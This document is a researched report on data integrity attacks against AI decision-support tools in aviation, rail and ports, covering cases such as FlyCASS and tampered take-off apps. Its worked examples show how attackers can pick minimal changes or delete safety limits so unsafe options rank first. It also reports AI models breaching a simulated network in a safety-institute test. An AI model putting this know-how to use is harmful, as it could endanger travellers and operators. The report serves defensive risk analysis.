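# Data integrity attacks on AI decision-support systems in safety-critical transport

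## AI decision support in transport and the data it relies on

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action to a person, who then decides whether to take it. Transport organisations use them to manage air traffic, dispatch trains, plan maintenance and route vehicles. The person who receives the advice, called the operator, may be a traffic manager, a controller, a train dispatcher, a pilot or a maintenance planner.

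The advice depends partly on live data, such as radar returns and satellite positions. Much of the rest is stored operational data, meaning records kept in files and databases, such as flight plans, timetables, speed restrictions, staff rosters and engine repair histories. If somebody changes one of these records without authority, the software can run as designed and still recommend the wrong thing, and the operator may have no reason to doubt it. A data integrity attack is a deliberate change of this kind, meant to make the people who rely on the data act wrongly.

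### Advice and automatic control

A decision-support system recommends an action, but nothing happens until a person acts. This distinguishes it from an automatic control system, which carries out its own decisions, as when train protection equipment brakes a speeding train without the driver's consent.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of dividing work between humans and software in railways, air traffic and power grids. The paper comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, and its authors include staff of the Swiss railway SBB and of two electricity grid operators. Under "AI-assisted full human control", software gathers and combines information and may propose a choice, but a human carries out every action. Under joint decision-making, human and software both observe,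 decide and act, so each must keep track of what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, software runs whole functions while a human coordinates them and steps in when something fails. Decision support covers the first arrangement and the part of the second in which software issues advice that the human can accept, reject or modify. Air traffic management is still close to the first arrangement, with people, from flight planners to controllers, ultimately responsible for safety.

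Under "full human control", as Leyli-abadi and colleagues define it, the software may still collect and interpret most of the information, so the operator is somewhat less independent than the term implies. An operator who checks a recommendation against a screen that draws on the same records is not checking it independently.

The time people have to review the software's recommendations also matters. Air traffic planners can work on traffic flows up to seven days before the day of operation, which gives them ample time, but a controller with aircraft on the screen has far less.

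### SMART: from data to decision

The most prominent recent example is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a traffic planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put into limited operation on 21 September 2026. It first covered flights at the three main Washington-area airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's extension to the airspace of all 22 US air route traffic control centers, which handle aircraft en route between airports. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), the developer, Air Space Intelligence, won a 12-year, $875 million contract in June.

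SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes, controller staffing, airline schedules, airport capacity and operational constraints, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Several of these streams are or contain stored records, such as schedules, staffing rosters and declared airport capacities, which somebody entered earlier and somebody could change.

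The software uses these inputs to predict where demand will exceed capacity. It then recommends schedule changes, routes and the arrival order of aircraft, according to an Ars Technica report relayed in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The aim is to reroute flights before congestion builds.

Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, reports that a team of FAA specialists in Washington reviews the software's output and decides which scheduling recommendations to forward to the FAA's national air traffic command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center relays them to each facility whose airspace is affected, and managers there accept or decline them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers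 are in charge.

So at least three groups of people handle a SMART recommendation before it affects a flight, but they may not all be able to spot a false input. A local manager would probably notice a wrong staffing figure at their own facility, but is less likely to know that the recorded capacity of an airport a thousand miles away is wrong. The specialists in Washington may have no other figure to compare it with.

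The FAA says that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time in total. The agency's figures do not show how many of those flights traffic managers would have rerouted without the tool. They are evidence that staff act on SMART's recommendations, which matters most for data integrity, but they do not show how the tool behaves when its inputs are wrong.

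In a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress called for a pause in the Washington rollout of SMART. They asked which AI models the tool uses, how the FAA had validated their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather, during outages and with "degraded data". They also asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment and whether it had shortened any review to meet the launch date. Finally, they asked whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, a federal category that requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate operator training.

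The lawmakers also asked what training the tool's users had received, how much weight controllers and traffic specialists should give to a recommendation, whether they could override it, and whether anyone records the overrides. Several sources had told the lawmakers that frontline safety staff learned of the rollout only days in advance, or not at all. The lawmakers said automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, was a particular worry for an overworked workforce.

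A week before the letter, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said a conversation with the FAA administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his concerns. But the FAA did not address the questions about testing and training when it announced the national extension. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider deployment, and the extension came on day 50.

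On 24 November a group of 24 House Democrats wrote again, saying they had yet to receive "any substantive information" proving proper validation and asking for the data behind it by 30 November (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, so it may have replied privately. The FAA may well have tested SMART thoroughly, including against bad data, but outsiders have no published evidence from which to judge.

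No attack on SMART is known. The nationwide ground stop of 13 November, three days after the extension, raised suspicion, and the lawmakers mentioned it in their second letter. It lasted nearly five hours and led to cancellations for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had caused a reboot, a crash and an outage, and the White House saw no indication of a "nefarious act" (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

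Because of that separation, a false value inside SMART cannot by itself cause an instruction to reach a controller's screen or an aircraft. It can still affect the decision of a manager who accepts a recommendation based on it.

### Railway dispatching and maintenance planning

Railway dispatchers face a similar problem, but trains have far less room to manoeuvre. When a train runs late or a line closes, dispatchers must decide which train waits, which goes first and which takes another route. SBB's Rail Control System monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite the automatic dispatching assistant at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, as an example of work on better and faster rerouting.

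Most traditional systems of this kind use operations research (mathematical optimisation) rather than machine learning, but both approaches are vulnerable to false data. If a timetable contains a false entry, an optimiser will find the best plan for conditions that differ from those on the actual railway. A learned model can make the same error, and it carries the extra risk that its training data were false.

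Suppose someone deletes a temporary speed restriction from the database used by a dispatcher's software. The software then predicts that a freight train will clear a junction several minutes earlier than it can, and recommends sending it ahead of a passenger service. The dispatcher agrees, and the passenger train waits. Railway interlocking, the signalling logic that prevents conflicting routes, still keeps the two trains apart. It is an example of an independent safety layer, meaning a protection that does not rely on the recommendation.

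AI4REALNET has begun to include disturbances of this general kind in its tests. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes an evaluation plan with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, in which software agents simulate cyberattacks and failures in power grids, railways and air traffic. Because the tests run in simulators, their results will apply to the methods under study and only indirectly to working control rooms.

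Predictive maintenance software estimates how soon a component is likely to fail, using sensor readings and records of past inspections, repairs and hours in use. It then recommends an inspection or a replacement, and a maintenance planner decides when to take the vehicle or aircraft out of service. If a record falsely shows that a wheel bearing was replaced, the software counts the bearing's age from the false date and recommends a later inspection than the old bearing needs. A planner who postpones the inspection may see nothing unusual for months, whereas a dispatcher may discover a poor recommendation within minutes because the trains are visibly in the wrong order.

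### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security specialists usually define data security by three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Availability means the data are there when people need them. Integrity means nobody has changed the data without authority and no accident has altered them.

An intruder who copies the controller staffing roster breaches confidentiality, but the roster is still correct and recommendations based on it are unaffected. The telecommunications failure of 13 November was a loss of availability. It was costly and obvious, and the FAA could respond by stopping departures. An intruder who changes the roster so that a fully staffed facility appears short of controllers breaches integrity. The screens still work, but the software recommends moving traffic away from airspace that could have handled it.

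The lawmakers' November questions about backups in case of "issues or outages impacting SMART" were mostly about availability. A tool can have an excellent plan for outages and still be unable to detect a carefully chosen false value. The lawmakers' October question about degraded data was closer to integrity, although data can degrade without tampering.

Data integrity is also a concern for both safety and security specialists. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious people. Established sectors, including aviation, have long treated the two separately. A data integrity attack starts as a security failure and may become a safety failure if other protections don't stop the harm. A safety review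 that considers only accidents can miss the attack, and a security review can miss any resulting harm if it stops at the database.

### Four kinds of bad data

People often use "bad data" or "data attack" for four different problems. An airport's arrival capacity, the number of aircraft it can accept in an hour, illustrates how they differ.

An attacker can alter a stored record, for example by changing the capacity from 40 to 30, either directly or through a person or program that can edit it. The false value comes from the proper source in the proper format, and it affects every calculation that uses it until somebody corrects it. The attacker does not need to be near the airport.

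*Spoofing live signals* means transmitting false radio signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position or displays an aircraft that is not there. This leaves the capacity record unchanged but gives the software false information about the traffic that will use that capacity. Spoofing generally requires a transmitter within range, and the false signals end when the transmitter stops. The effects can last longer if a system saves the false positions, because they then become stored records. Researchers use the term "false data injection" for feeding chosen false values to a system that estimates, predicts or controls, whether those values are live measurements or stored data. A result about false data injection therefore may not apply to stored records.

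Some models learn from past examples how traffic responds to weather, staffing and demand. Data poisoning means altering those examples so that the trained model is wrong. Qi and colleagues treat it as an attack on the integrity of training data, separate from attacks on the inputs to a finished model. If an attacker changes today's capacity figure, staff can restore it and run the calculation again. But if three years of historical capacity figures were changed before training, the recommendation can be wrong even when today's figure is correct, and staff have to clean the historical data and retrain the model.

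Accidental corruption occurs when, for example, a clerk types 30 instead of 40, a software update truncates a field, or two databases fall out of sync. It can have the same immediate effect on the recommendation as an attack. Most field evidence about false data in transport concerns accidental errors, and these cases are good evidence of what a wrong value can do once it is in the system.

Accidental faults are much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is, or of how well defences would hold. They recur at fairly stable rates, as Qi and colleagues point out, so engineers can estimate their probability from past data. Attackers act deliberately, and one who controls a weakness that accident would trigger once in a million operations may be able to trigger it every time. An attacker can also pick a value that looks ordinary, whereas a random error will sometimes produce an obviously wrong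 one, such as a capacity of 4,000.

### From record to effect

A false value leads to a consequence through five stages: record, computation, recommendation, operator and effect. In the airport example, suppose the true capacity is 30 arrivals an hour and an attacker changes the record to 40 (the figures are invented). Airlines have scheduled 38 arrivals between five and six o'clock. The software compares 38 with 40, finds no congestion, and recommends no change. The traffic manager sees a busy but manageable hour and leaves the schedule alone. The airport is then due to receive eight more aircraft than it can accept in that hour, so controllers have to hold or divert the excess.

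If the error is reversed, so that the true capacity is 40 but the recorded capacity is 30, the software reports that arrivals exceed capacity by eight and recommends delaying eight flights. If the manager agrees, those flights are delayed unnecessarily.

An attack can fail at any stage. The database may reject the unauthorised edit, the altered value may have little effect on the computation, or the manager may know the airport well enough to object to the result. Even if none of these stops the attack, controllers and collision-avoidance equipment can still keep the aircraft apart, although they cannot undo the delays to passengers.

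## Where stored transport data can be altered, and by whom

To alter a stored record, an attacker must be able to write to it. Many people in transport can do this for legitimate reasons, because airlines, railways, ports and their contractors all work from the same records. The table lists seven kinds of store and the people who normally enter, use and depend on the data. The details vary between countries and companies.

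| Store | Who writes to it | Who reads it | Advice that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight plans | Airline dispatchers and pilots file them; air traffic staff amend them | Controllers, traffic managers, airports | Congestion forecasts, reroutes, arrival order |
| Aeronautical databases (runways, routes, navigation aids, obstacles) | National information services publish the data; commercial suppliers repackage them | Pilots, dispatchers, controllers, traffic managers, onboard flight computers | Routes, approaches, take-off and landing calculations |
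| Aircraft performance tables | Manufacturers and data suppliers; sometimes the airline | Pilots and dispatchers | Thrust, take-off speeds, landing distance |
| Crew lists | Airline personnel staff; contractors who host the lists | Gate agents, security officers, crew schedulers | Who may enter a cockpit or work a flight |
| Timetables and speed restrictions | Railway planners; track engineers and control-room staff | Dispatchers, signallers, drivers | Train order at junctions, rerouting |
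| Maintenance records | Mechanics, inspectors, outside repair shops | Maintenance planners and engineers | When to inspect or replace a part |
| Cargo records | Shippers, freight agents, shipping lines, port terminals | Terminal planners, customs officers, hauliers | Where to stack a container, when to release or inspect it |

A false entry lasts much longer in some of these stores than in others. Most flight plans are relevant for only a day. Users receive a new edition of an aeronautical database about once a month, under an international schedule called AIRAC, and it will overwrite a false value unless the attacker changed the value at the source. A maintenance record can stay in use for the life of a component, and nobody has a routine reason to re-enter it.

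Munro (2024), in *Hacking Electronic Flight Bags. Airbus NAVBLUE Flysmart+ Manager*, explains that the AIRAC schedule exists so that pilots, dispatchers, controllers, traffic managers and flight computers all have the same information. This prevents dangerous mismatches, such as between a pilot's chart and a controller's, but it also means that an error at the source reaches everybody. Some airport databases also hold NOTAMs, which tell pilots and dispatchers about temporary changes or hazards. Altered NOTAM text causes separate problems when a language model summarises it.

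### Insiders, stolen credentials and suppliers

An insider, such as a clerk, mechanic or database administrator, may already have permission to change records. Insiders also know what an ordinary entry looks like, so they can choose a false value that colleagues will accept. An outsider can steal an employee's password and use that employee's access to the database. Attackers can also alter data through a supplier that hosts the records, produces the data or maintains the software. That usually takes more work, but one change at a supplier can affect many customers.

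*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attackers of automated railways mainly by motive. States want sabotage, espionage or disruption during a conflict. Criminals want money, usually through ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays). Politically motivated hackers want attention. Insiders may have a grievance, act under coercion or make a mistake. The categories overlap, since a criminal group can bribe an insider and a state can use criminals' tools.

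Motive affects how likely an attacker is to alter data quietly. A ransomware gang needs its victim to notice the attack. A smuggler wants the port to keep running normally while one container goes to the wrong people, and a saboteur may want an error that looks accidental.

The best-known case of criminals breaking into transport records occurred at the port of Antwerp. According to BBC News' *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack*, prosecutors alleged that a Dutch-based trafficking group hired hackers to enter the networks of at least two companies there, over about two years from June 2011. The traffickers had hidden cocaine and heroin in containers of legitimate goods from South America and wanted to collect them before the owners did. The hackers first emailed malicious software to staff. When the companies discovered the breach and installed a firewall, the hackers broke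 into the premises and fitted devices that recorded what employees typed. Workers became suspicious only when entire containers disappeared.

In the BBC's account, the hackers breached confidentiality but did not change the data. They obtained the containers' locations and security details, which allowed the traffickers to send their own lorry drivers. ASIS International's *Hackers Turn to Cargo Crime* (2014) reports that the hackers also manipulated container data to make the cargo look like harmless goods such as bananas and timber. This is hard to reconcile with the BBC's report that the containers really did hold bananas and timber, with drugs among them, because the traffickers would then have had little reason to falsify the description. Antwerp is therefore weak evidence that criminals have altered cargo records, though it is good evidence that they will pay for access to them.

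OCCRP's *Inside Job*, an investigation based partly on court records, describes a Dutch hacker who entered systems at Rotterdam and Antwerp, sold data to cocaine traffickers and advised them which containers would best hide their goods. Munro, who reviewed court papers and decrypted messages with the journalists, judges in *Did security gaps at Antwerp port enable drug smuggling operations?* (2024) that the hacking took little skill. He also mentions evidence that traffickers hired hackers to misdirect containers, which would involve changing data or instructions, but gives few details.

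Traffickers can also rely on port workers instead of hackers. A Europol report described by Maritime Professional found that criminals increasingly misuse container reference codes to get goods out of ports. Networks of corrupt workers help them, some for bribes and some under intimidation. Stronger passwords do little to stop employees who already have access, and a port cannot easily remove that access because they need it to release containers.

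### FlyCASS and airline crew lists

Crew lists help staff decide who may skip airport security screening and who may sit in a cockpit. In the United States, the Known Crewmember programme lets pilots and flight attendants bypass screening, and the Cockpit Access Security System shows a gate agent whether a visiting pilot may use a spare cockpit seat. Both rely on the person's airline to confirm that they work there. A central hub sends each query to that airline's system. Some smaller airlines used an outside web service, FlyCASS, to manage their crew lists and answer the queries.

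In 2024 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that outsiders could enter FlyCASS without a valid password (*Bypassing airport security via SQL injection*, ian.sh). They gained administrator control of one airline's crew list and added a fictional employee with a test photograph. The system required no second approval. When they looked up the name, both programmes listed the employee as authorised. MITRE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2024-8395*, confirms that an attacker needed no login.

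The FlyCASS case shows more clearly than the Antwerp case how a changed record leads to wrong advice. The researchers altered stored data, and the system that security staff consult then returned a false answer. The airlines' own security made no difference, because the weakness was with a supplier that appeared to consist of one person.

Carroll and Curry began reporting the flaw to the authorities on 23 April 2024. On 7 May the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that FlyCASS was no longer connected to either programme.

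According to Carroll and Curry, the press office of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs Known Crewmember, said nobody could use the flaw to pass a checkpoint because the agency vets new members before issuing the barcode they present. The researchers replied that officers could type in an employee number instead. They say the TSA then deleted the part of its website that mentioned this option. They also pointed out that an intruder could have changed the name and photograph on an existing entry, which would probably have avoided any vetting of new members.

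The TSA's argument is reasonable for an invented employee with no barcode, provided that officers insist on seeing one. It is much weaker if an attacker alters an existing entry. Carroll and Curry do not describe trying to pass a real checkpoint, so it is unclear whether an officer would have noticed something wrong.

### Pilots' take-off performance apps

Before take-off, pilots work out how much thrust they need, the speed beyond which they can no longer safely abort, and the speed at which to lift the nose. Many use an app on an electronic flight bag, a tablet or laptop that replaces paper manuals. The app recommends these values based on the day's weather, the aircraft's weight, and stored data on runways, obstacles and aircraft performance.

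Pen Test Partners, a British security company that employs Munro, has found weaknesses in several of these products. Its *Airbus Navblue Flysmart LPC-NG issues* (2024) describes the most detailed demonstration, on an Airbus app for Windows that could not detect changes to its data files. The testers lengthened a Heathrow runway in the data from 3,658 to 4,658 metres and removed the obstacles near it. For the same weather, weight and thrust setting, the app then calculated that an aircraft aborting its take-off would stop with 1,649 metres to spare, up from 38 metres.

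Pilots often use less than full thrust when they have runway to spare, because it reduces engine wear. The false margin would encourage them to choose a lower setting than the real runway allowed. Pen Test Partners put the resulting overrun in an aborted take-off at 666 metres, although their figures seem to imply a much smaller one. At the lower thrust, the app showed a stopping margin of 983 metres, but the recorded runway length was 1,000 metres too long, so the aircraft would stop about 17 metres past the real end, though even a short overrun can be dangerous.

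Pilots might have noticed the false runway length by comparing it with their charts. Missing obstacles would have been harder to spot, because the app did not display obstacles automatically. In a landing test, the testers made the app treat "medium" braking conditions as "good". A pilot would still have selected "medium", but the app would have calculated a landing distance of 1,878 metres, which was 338 metres too short.

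Airbus called the proposed fix a product improvement and argued that airlines were responsible for securing their devices. It also said a real attack would be difficult. Its procedures call for calculations on two devices, so an attacker would have to corrupt both in the same way. If pilots carry their own devices, the attacker would need to know who was flying with whom and repeat the work after each data update. Pen Test Partners answered that many aircraft may fly with only one working device and that not all airlines follow the procedure Airbus described.

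European guidance on these devices already recommended that the program check the integrity of its performance files before calculating. When Pen Test Partners approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the regulator agreed and contacted Airbus. Airbus fixed the flaw less than two weeks later, about three years after the first report. This account comes from one party to the dispute, but it includes long extracts from Airbus's replies.

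Boeing's Onboard Performance Tool had a similar gap, which Pen Test Partners reported in September 2020. Boeing responded with version 4.70 and a service bulletin to airlines, and coordinated the publication of Lomas (2022), *Database Integrity Vulnerabilities in Boeing's Onboard Performance Tool*. Lomas considers exploitation unlikely, since an attacker would normally need physical access to the device and both pilots should make the calculation. But he says airlines' procedures rarely require independent calculations and usually ask pilots only to cross-check the values they typed in. That check would not reveal an altered table, because correct inputs can still produce a wrong result.

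Flysmart+ Manager is an Airbus app that delivers airline data to pilots' iPads. Munro found that a disabled security setting exposed its downloads to tampering on untrusted networks, such as hotel Wi-Fi. Airbus reproduced the problem within a month of the June 2022 report and confirmed in May 2023 that it had told customers about a mitigation. Pen Test Partners' *EFB vulnerability in Lufthansa's Lido eRouteManual* describes an integrity check that testers could bypass to alter the approach charts shown to pilots. Lufthansa Systems added protection in release 5.11.

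These were all tests by researchers, and none of the posts describes an attack on an airline. Most of the weaknesses also required access to a particular device, which limits how many aircraft one attacker could affect. Lomas warns that tampering with the data at a supplier or an airline would be much harder but could affect an entire fleet. Both pilots' devices would then hold the same false value, so comparing them would not reveal the error. This is the strongest reason to treat the systems that produce these databases as critical to flight safety, as he recommends. Digital signatures and access rules can protect them.

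### What the 2026 railway studies rank highest

Two teams that studied railway security in 2026 focused more on signals and network connections than on timetables or other stored records. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026) examines the European standard for signalling and train radio. The team modelled the system's equipment and the data passing between its parts, identified 191 risks, and scored each by combining the difficulty of the attack with the worst damage it could cause.

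With only the basic protections in place and no automatic driving, 68 of the 191 risks were rated very high, 62 high, 44 moderate and 17 low. Balises, the transponders on the track that send data to passing trains, accounted for many of the very high risks. The older railway radio system, GSM-R, was another major source. An attacker can jam a balise with makeshift equipment. Forging its messages takes more expertise and time near the track, but could lead to a collision.

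The number of very high risks fell to nine when the team assumed that every protection in the standard and several of their own proposals were in place, along with a complete move to a form of train control that relies much less on balises. These nine involved jamming radio or flooding computers with internet traffic, which would mostly stop trains.

The counts are only a rough guide, because one basic weakness can appear in many of the 191 risks. Darowski and colleagues also warn that a risk may keep its high rating even after a protection has reduced the possible outcome from a collision to a delay.

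Their model leaves out the interlocking and the dispatcher's timetable database. The European system does transmit some information that starts as stored records, including temporary speed restrictions and, for automatic driving, timetable data. Encryption can stop somebody from changing these values between the control centre and the train, but if somebody had already changed a restriction in the database, the system would securely deliver the false value.

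Athar and colleagues cover a wider range of railway systems, with an emphasis on freight and main lines. They consider the most consequential points of attack to be train detection and location, signalling communications, level crossings, remote diagnostics, suppliers' access and AI-based monitoring. Remote diagnostics and suppliers' access probably matter most for stored data, because an intruder could use them to reach maintenance systems. The list reflects the team's judgement, based on a narrative review of research and selected incidents, and is not an estimate of how often each attack happens.

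Athar and colleagues' case studies include six incidents between 2008 and 2023. In Łódź in 2008 and across Poland in 2023, people sent unauthorised commands directly to tram points or train radios. The other four incidents affected ticketing, scheduling, passenger information or a supplier's service. In Denmark in 2022, trains stopped after an attack on a supplier led to the shutdown of an app that drivers needed, even though nobody had breached the railway's own network. In their accounts of the six incidents, nobody planted a plausible false entry in a timetable or maintenance record.

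### How AI has changed the cost of intrusion

Many of these intrusions took little skill, but breaking into a well-protected network used to require expertise that few people had. AI has made it much easier. On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports a test of the two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network to date. Both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

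Progress had been fast. The institute had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger controls, and its designers had not planted a vulnerability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

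The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary user of the public versions could do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was a simulated company network, not an air traffic or railway system.

After getting into a network, an intruder attacking data integrity still has to find the right record, change it without breaking anything else, and choose a value that the operator will believe. A capable model could probably help with these steps too, but success on Zero Energy is not direct evidence that it can.

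Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs, partly because capable open models are cheap. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

AI increases the risk to small suppliers like FlyCASS because software can cheaply search many websites for flaws that only a curious researcher might once have found. It changes less for insiders, who already have access to the records and know how they should look.

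### Attacks on the data behind AI tools

None of these port, airline and railway cases is a confirmed attack on data used by an AI transport tool. FlyCASS is the closest in method, because the researchers changed a stored record and the system returned a false answer, but they did it as a test and the system did not use AI.

Public reports are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Athar and colleagues describe reporting of railway incidents as incomplete and biased towards visible disruptions, and Munro found that shipping companies rarely report hacking. An attack that stops trains is hard to hide, but if somebody lowers an airport's recorded capacity and eight flights leave late, staff may blame the delays on a busy afternoon and never check the capacity figure.

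## How an altered value changes a recommendation

Many decision-support tools predict each option's delay, fuel use, wear or monetary cost, then recommend the option with the lowest predicted value that the rules allow. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) study this two-step approach in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* and mention vehicle routing as one of its uses.

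The software uses some stored records to estimate a cost, such as the number of passengers on a train, and others to limit what it may recommend, such as the maximum speed on damaged track. A false estimate usually does limited harm, but a false limit can make a dangerous option look like the best one.

### Which train to hold

Suppose two trains are approaching a junction and one has to wait. Train A carries 400 passengers and would have to wait 2 minutes. Train B carries 250 passengers and would have to wait 3 minutes. The tool multiplies passengers by minutes (all the figures are invented):

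- Holding A costs 400 × 2 = 800 passenger-minutes.
- Holding B costs 250 × 3 = 750 passenger-minutes.

The tool recommends holding train B. Someone then changes B's stored load from 250 to 270 passengers. The predicted delay from holding B rises to 810 passenger-minutes, so the tool recommends holding train A instead. The actual number of passengers has not changed, so holding A causes 800 passenger-minutes of delay, whereas holding B would have caused 750. The difference is 50 passenger-minutes, or less than five seconds for each of the 650 people on board.

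A slightly smaller change would have had no effect. With a stored load of 266, the apparent penalty for holding B is 798, and the tool still recommends it. At 267, the penalty is 801 and the recommendation changes. A load of 2,000 also changes it, but the loss is still 50 and a dispatcher is much more likely to notice. An attacker therefore does best to target a decision that was already close and alter the value just enough to change the recommendation.

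Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern for larger problems, in which the costs of many choices add up. They divide all possible cost predictions into regions, one for each decision. A prediction error of any size does no harm if the predicted and true costs fall in the same region. If the error pushes the prediction across a boundary, the decision changes and the loss jumps.

### A bound on the loss from wrong costs

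The loss has a simple upper limit. Suppose every predicted cost is within *e* of the true cost. Let *k* be the option the tool chooses and *b* the option that is actually best. Write C for a true cost and P for a predicted one.

1. C(*k*) ≤ P(*k*) + *e*, because no prediction is wrong by more than *e*.
2. P(*k*) ≤ P(*b*), because the tool chose *k* as the cheapest.
3. P(*b*) ≤ C(*b*) + *e*, again because no prediction is wrong by more than *e*.

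Together these give C(*k*) ≤ C(*b*) + 2*e*. The chosen option is worse than the best one by at most 2*e*.

In the train example, the predicted cost of holding B was wrong by 60, so the bound is 120, while the actual loss was 50. The bound is loose because only one of the two costs was wrong. An attacker who can change both loads can change each by less. Lowering A's load to 385 and raising B's to 260 gives predicted costs of 770 and 780, so the tool again holds A. Each cost is wrong by only 30, so the bound is 60, much closer to the loss of 50. Each load has changed by about 4%, whereas an attacker who changes only B's load has to raise it by almost 7%.

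*Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this bound for software that decides how to deliver customers' orders. That version includes twice the largest forecast error, scaled by how heavily a plan can use the options. It also includes a term for errors in evaluating the candidate plans and another for the loss when the software's shortlist leaves out the best plan. A dispatching tool that can't examine every possible plan would have similar losses even with perfect records.

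The bound limits the loss from a single decision, but a false record can affect many decisions. If the same false load changes 20 decisions a day, at 50 passenger-minutes each, the loss is 1,000 passenger-minutes a day until somebody corrects the record.

The error *e* is in the predicted cost, and it can be much larger than the error in the record. Suppose the timetable database wrongly shows a connecting train leaving five minutes later than it does. The tool holds a train for three minutes, expecting its passengers to make the connection, and 100 of them miss it. If the next train is an hour later, the five-minute error in one record produces an error of 6,000 passenger-minutes in the predicted cost. The bound still holds, but an error this large makes it too loose to guarantee much.

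### Values that set limits

The bound applies only if the tool has the right list of permitted options. Zhang and colleagues assume this in their model, where the costs may be wrong but the limits are fixed and correct. The order-fulfilment proof likewise compares only feasible plans.

In the train example, a third option is for train A to run at 100 km/h over the last 5 km before the junction and get through before B arrives, so that neither train waits. But engineers have found a defect in that stretch of track and imposed a temporary limit of 50 km/h. At that speed A needs six minutes instead of three, so the tool rules the option out. If somebody deletes the restriction from the database, the tool treats the option as permitted, predicts a delay of zero passenger-minutes, and recommends it.

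All the predicted costs are correct. Holding A would still cost 800 and holding B 750, and if A did run at 100 km/h, nobody would wait. So *e* is zero and the formula puts the loss at zero, although the plan has a train crossing defective track at twice the permitted speed. Giving every forbidden option an infinite true cost would not fix the formula, because *e* would then be infinite too and the bound would place no limit on the loss.

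Whether train A would go that fast depends on where the driver and the train protection equipment get the restriction. If they get it from a separate source, train A slows down and avoids the danger, but it reaches the junction three minutes later than planned and probably delays train B.

A speed restriction is both an estimate and a limit, because the software uses it to predict running times and to rule out speeds. A runway length mostly acts as a limit. Suppose a take-off app offers three thrust settings, with these invented figures for engine wear and for the distance needed to accelerate, abort the take-off and stop:

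| Thrust setting | Relative engine wear | Distance needed | Permitted if the recorded runway is 3,000 m | Permitted if the recorded runway is 3,400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 2,700 m | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced | 80 | 2,950 m | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest | 65 | 3,300 m | No | Yes |

The real runway is 3,000 metres long, so the app should recommend reduced thrust. If the stored length is changed to 3,400 metres, the app recommends the lowest thrust setting, at which an aborted take-off would need 300 metres more runway than there is. The wear figures are accurate in both cases. Pen Test Partners exploited the same weakness by increasing the stored length of a Heathrow runway.

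A false limit that is too strict usually costs money rather than reducing safety. If the stored runway length is 2,800 metres, the app recommends full thrust, which is safe but wears the engines more. At 2,600 metres, the app can't recommend any thrust setting, and somebody will probably investigate.

Limits are also attractive targets because organisations often impose them to rule out an option that is cheapest but unsafe. If an attacker removes such a limit, the system may well rank the unsafe option first. An attacker who alters an estimate instead has to find a decision where the options were already close.

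### How learned models differ

In the train example, the effect of a false record is easy to calculate because each extra passenger on B adds three passenger-minutes. A model trained on past examples has no such simple rule, and small changes to its inputs can have large effects.

CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* describes SafeOPS, a European project that ended in 2022 and studied how software could warn tower controllers that an aircraft was likely to abandon its landing and go around. Controllers found it acceptable for the software to miss some of these events, provided its predictions carried 90% confidence. That threshold works like the tipping point in the train example. If an altered input lowers the calculated probability from 91% to 89%, the warning disappears. Controllers who expect some misses would have little reason to suspect tampering.

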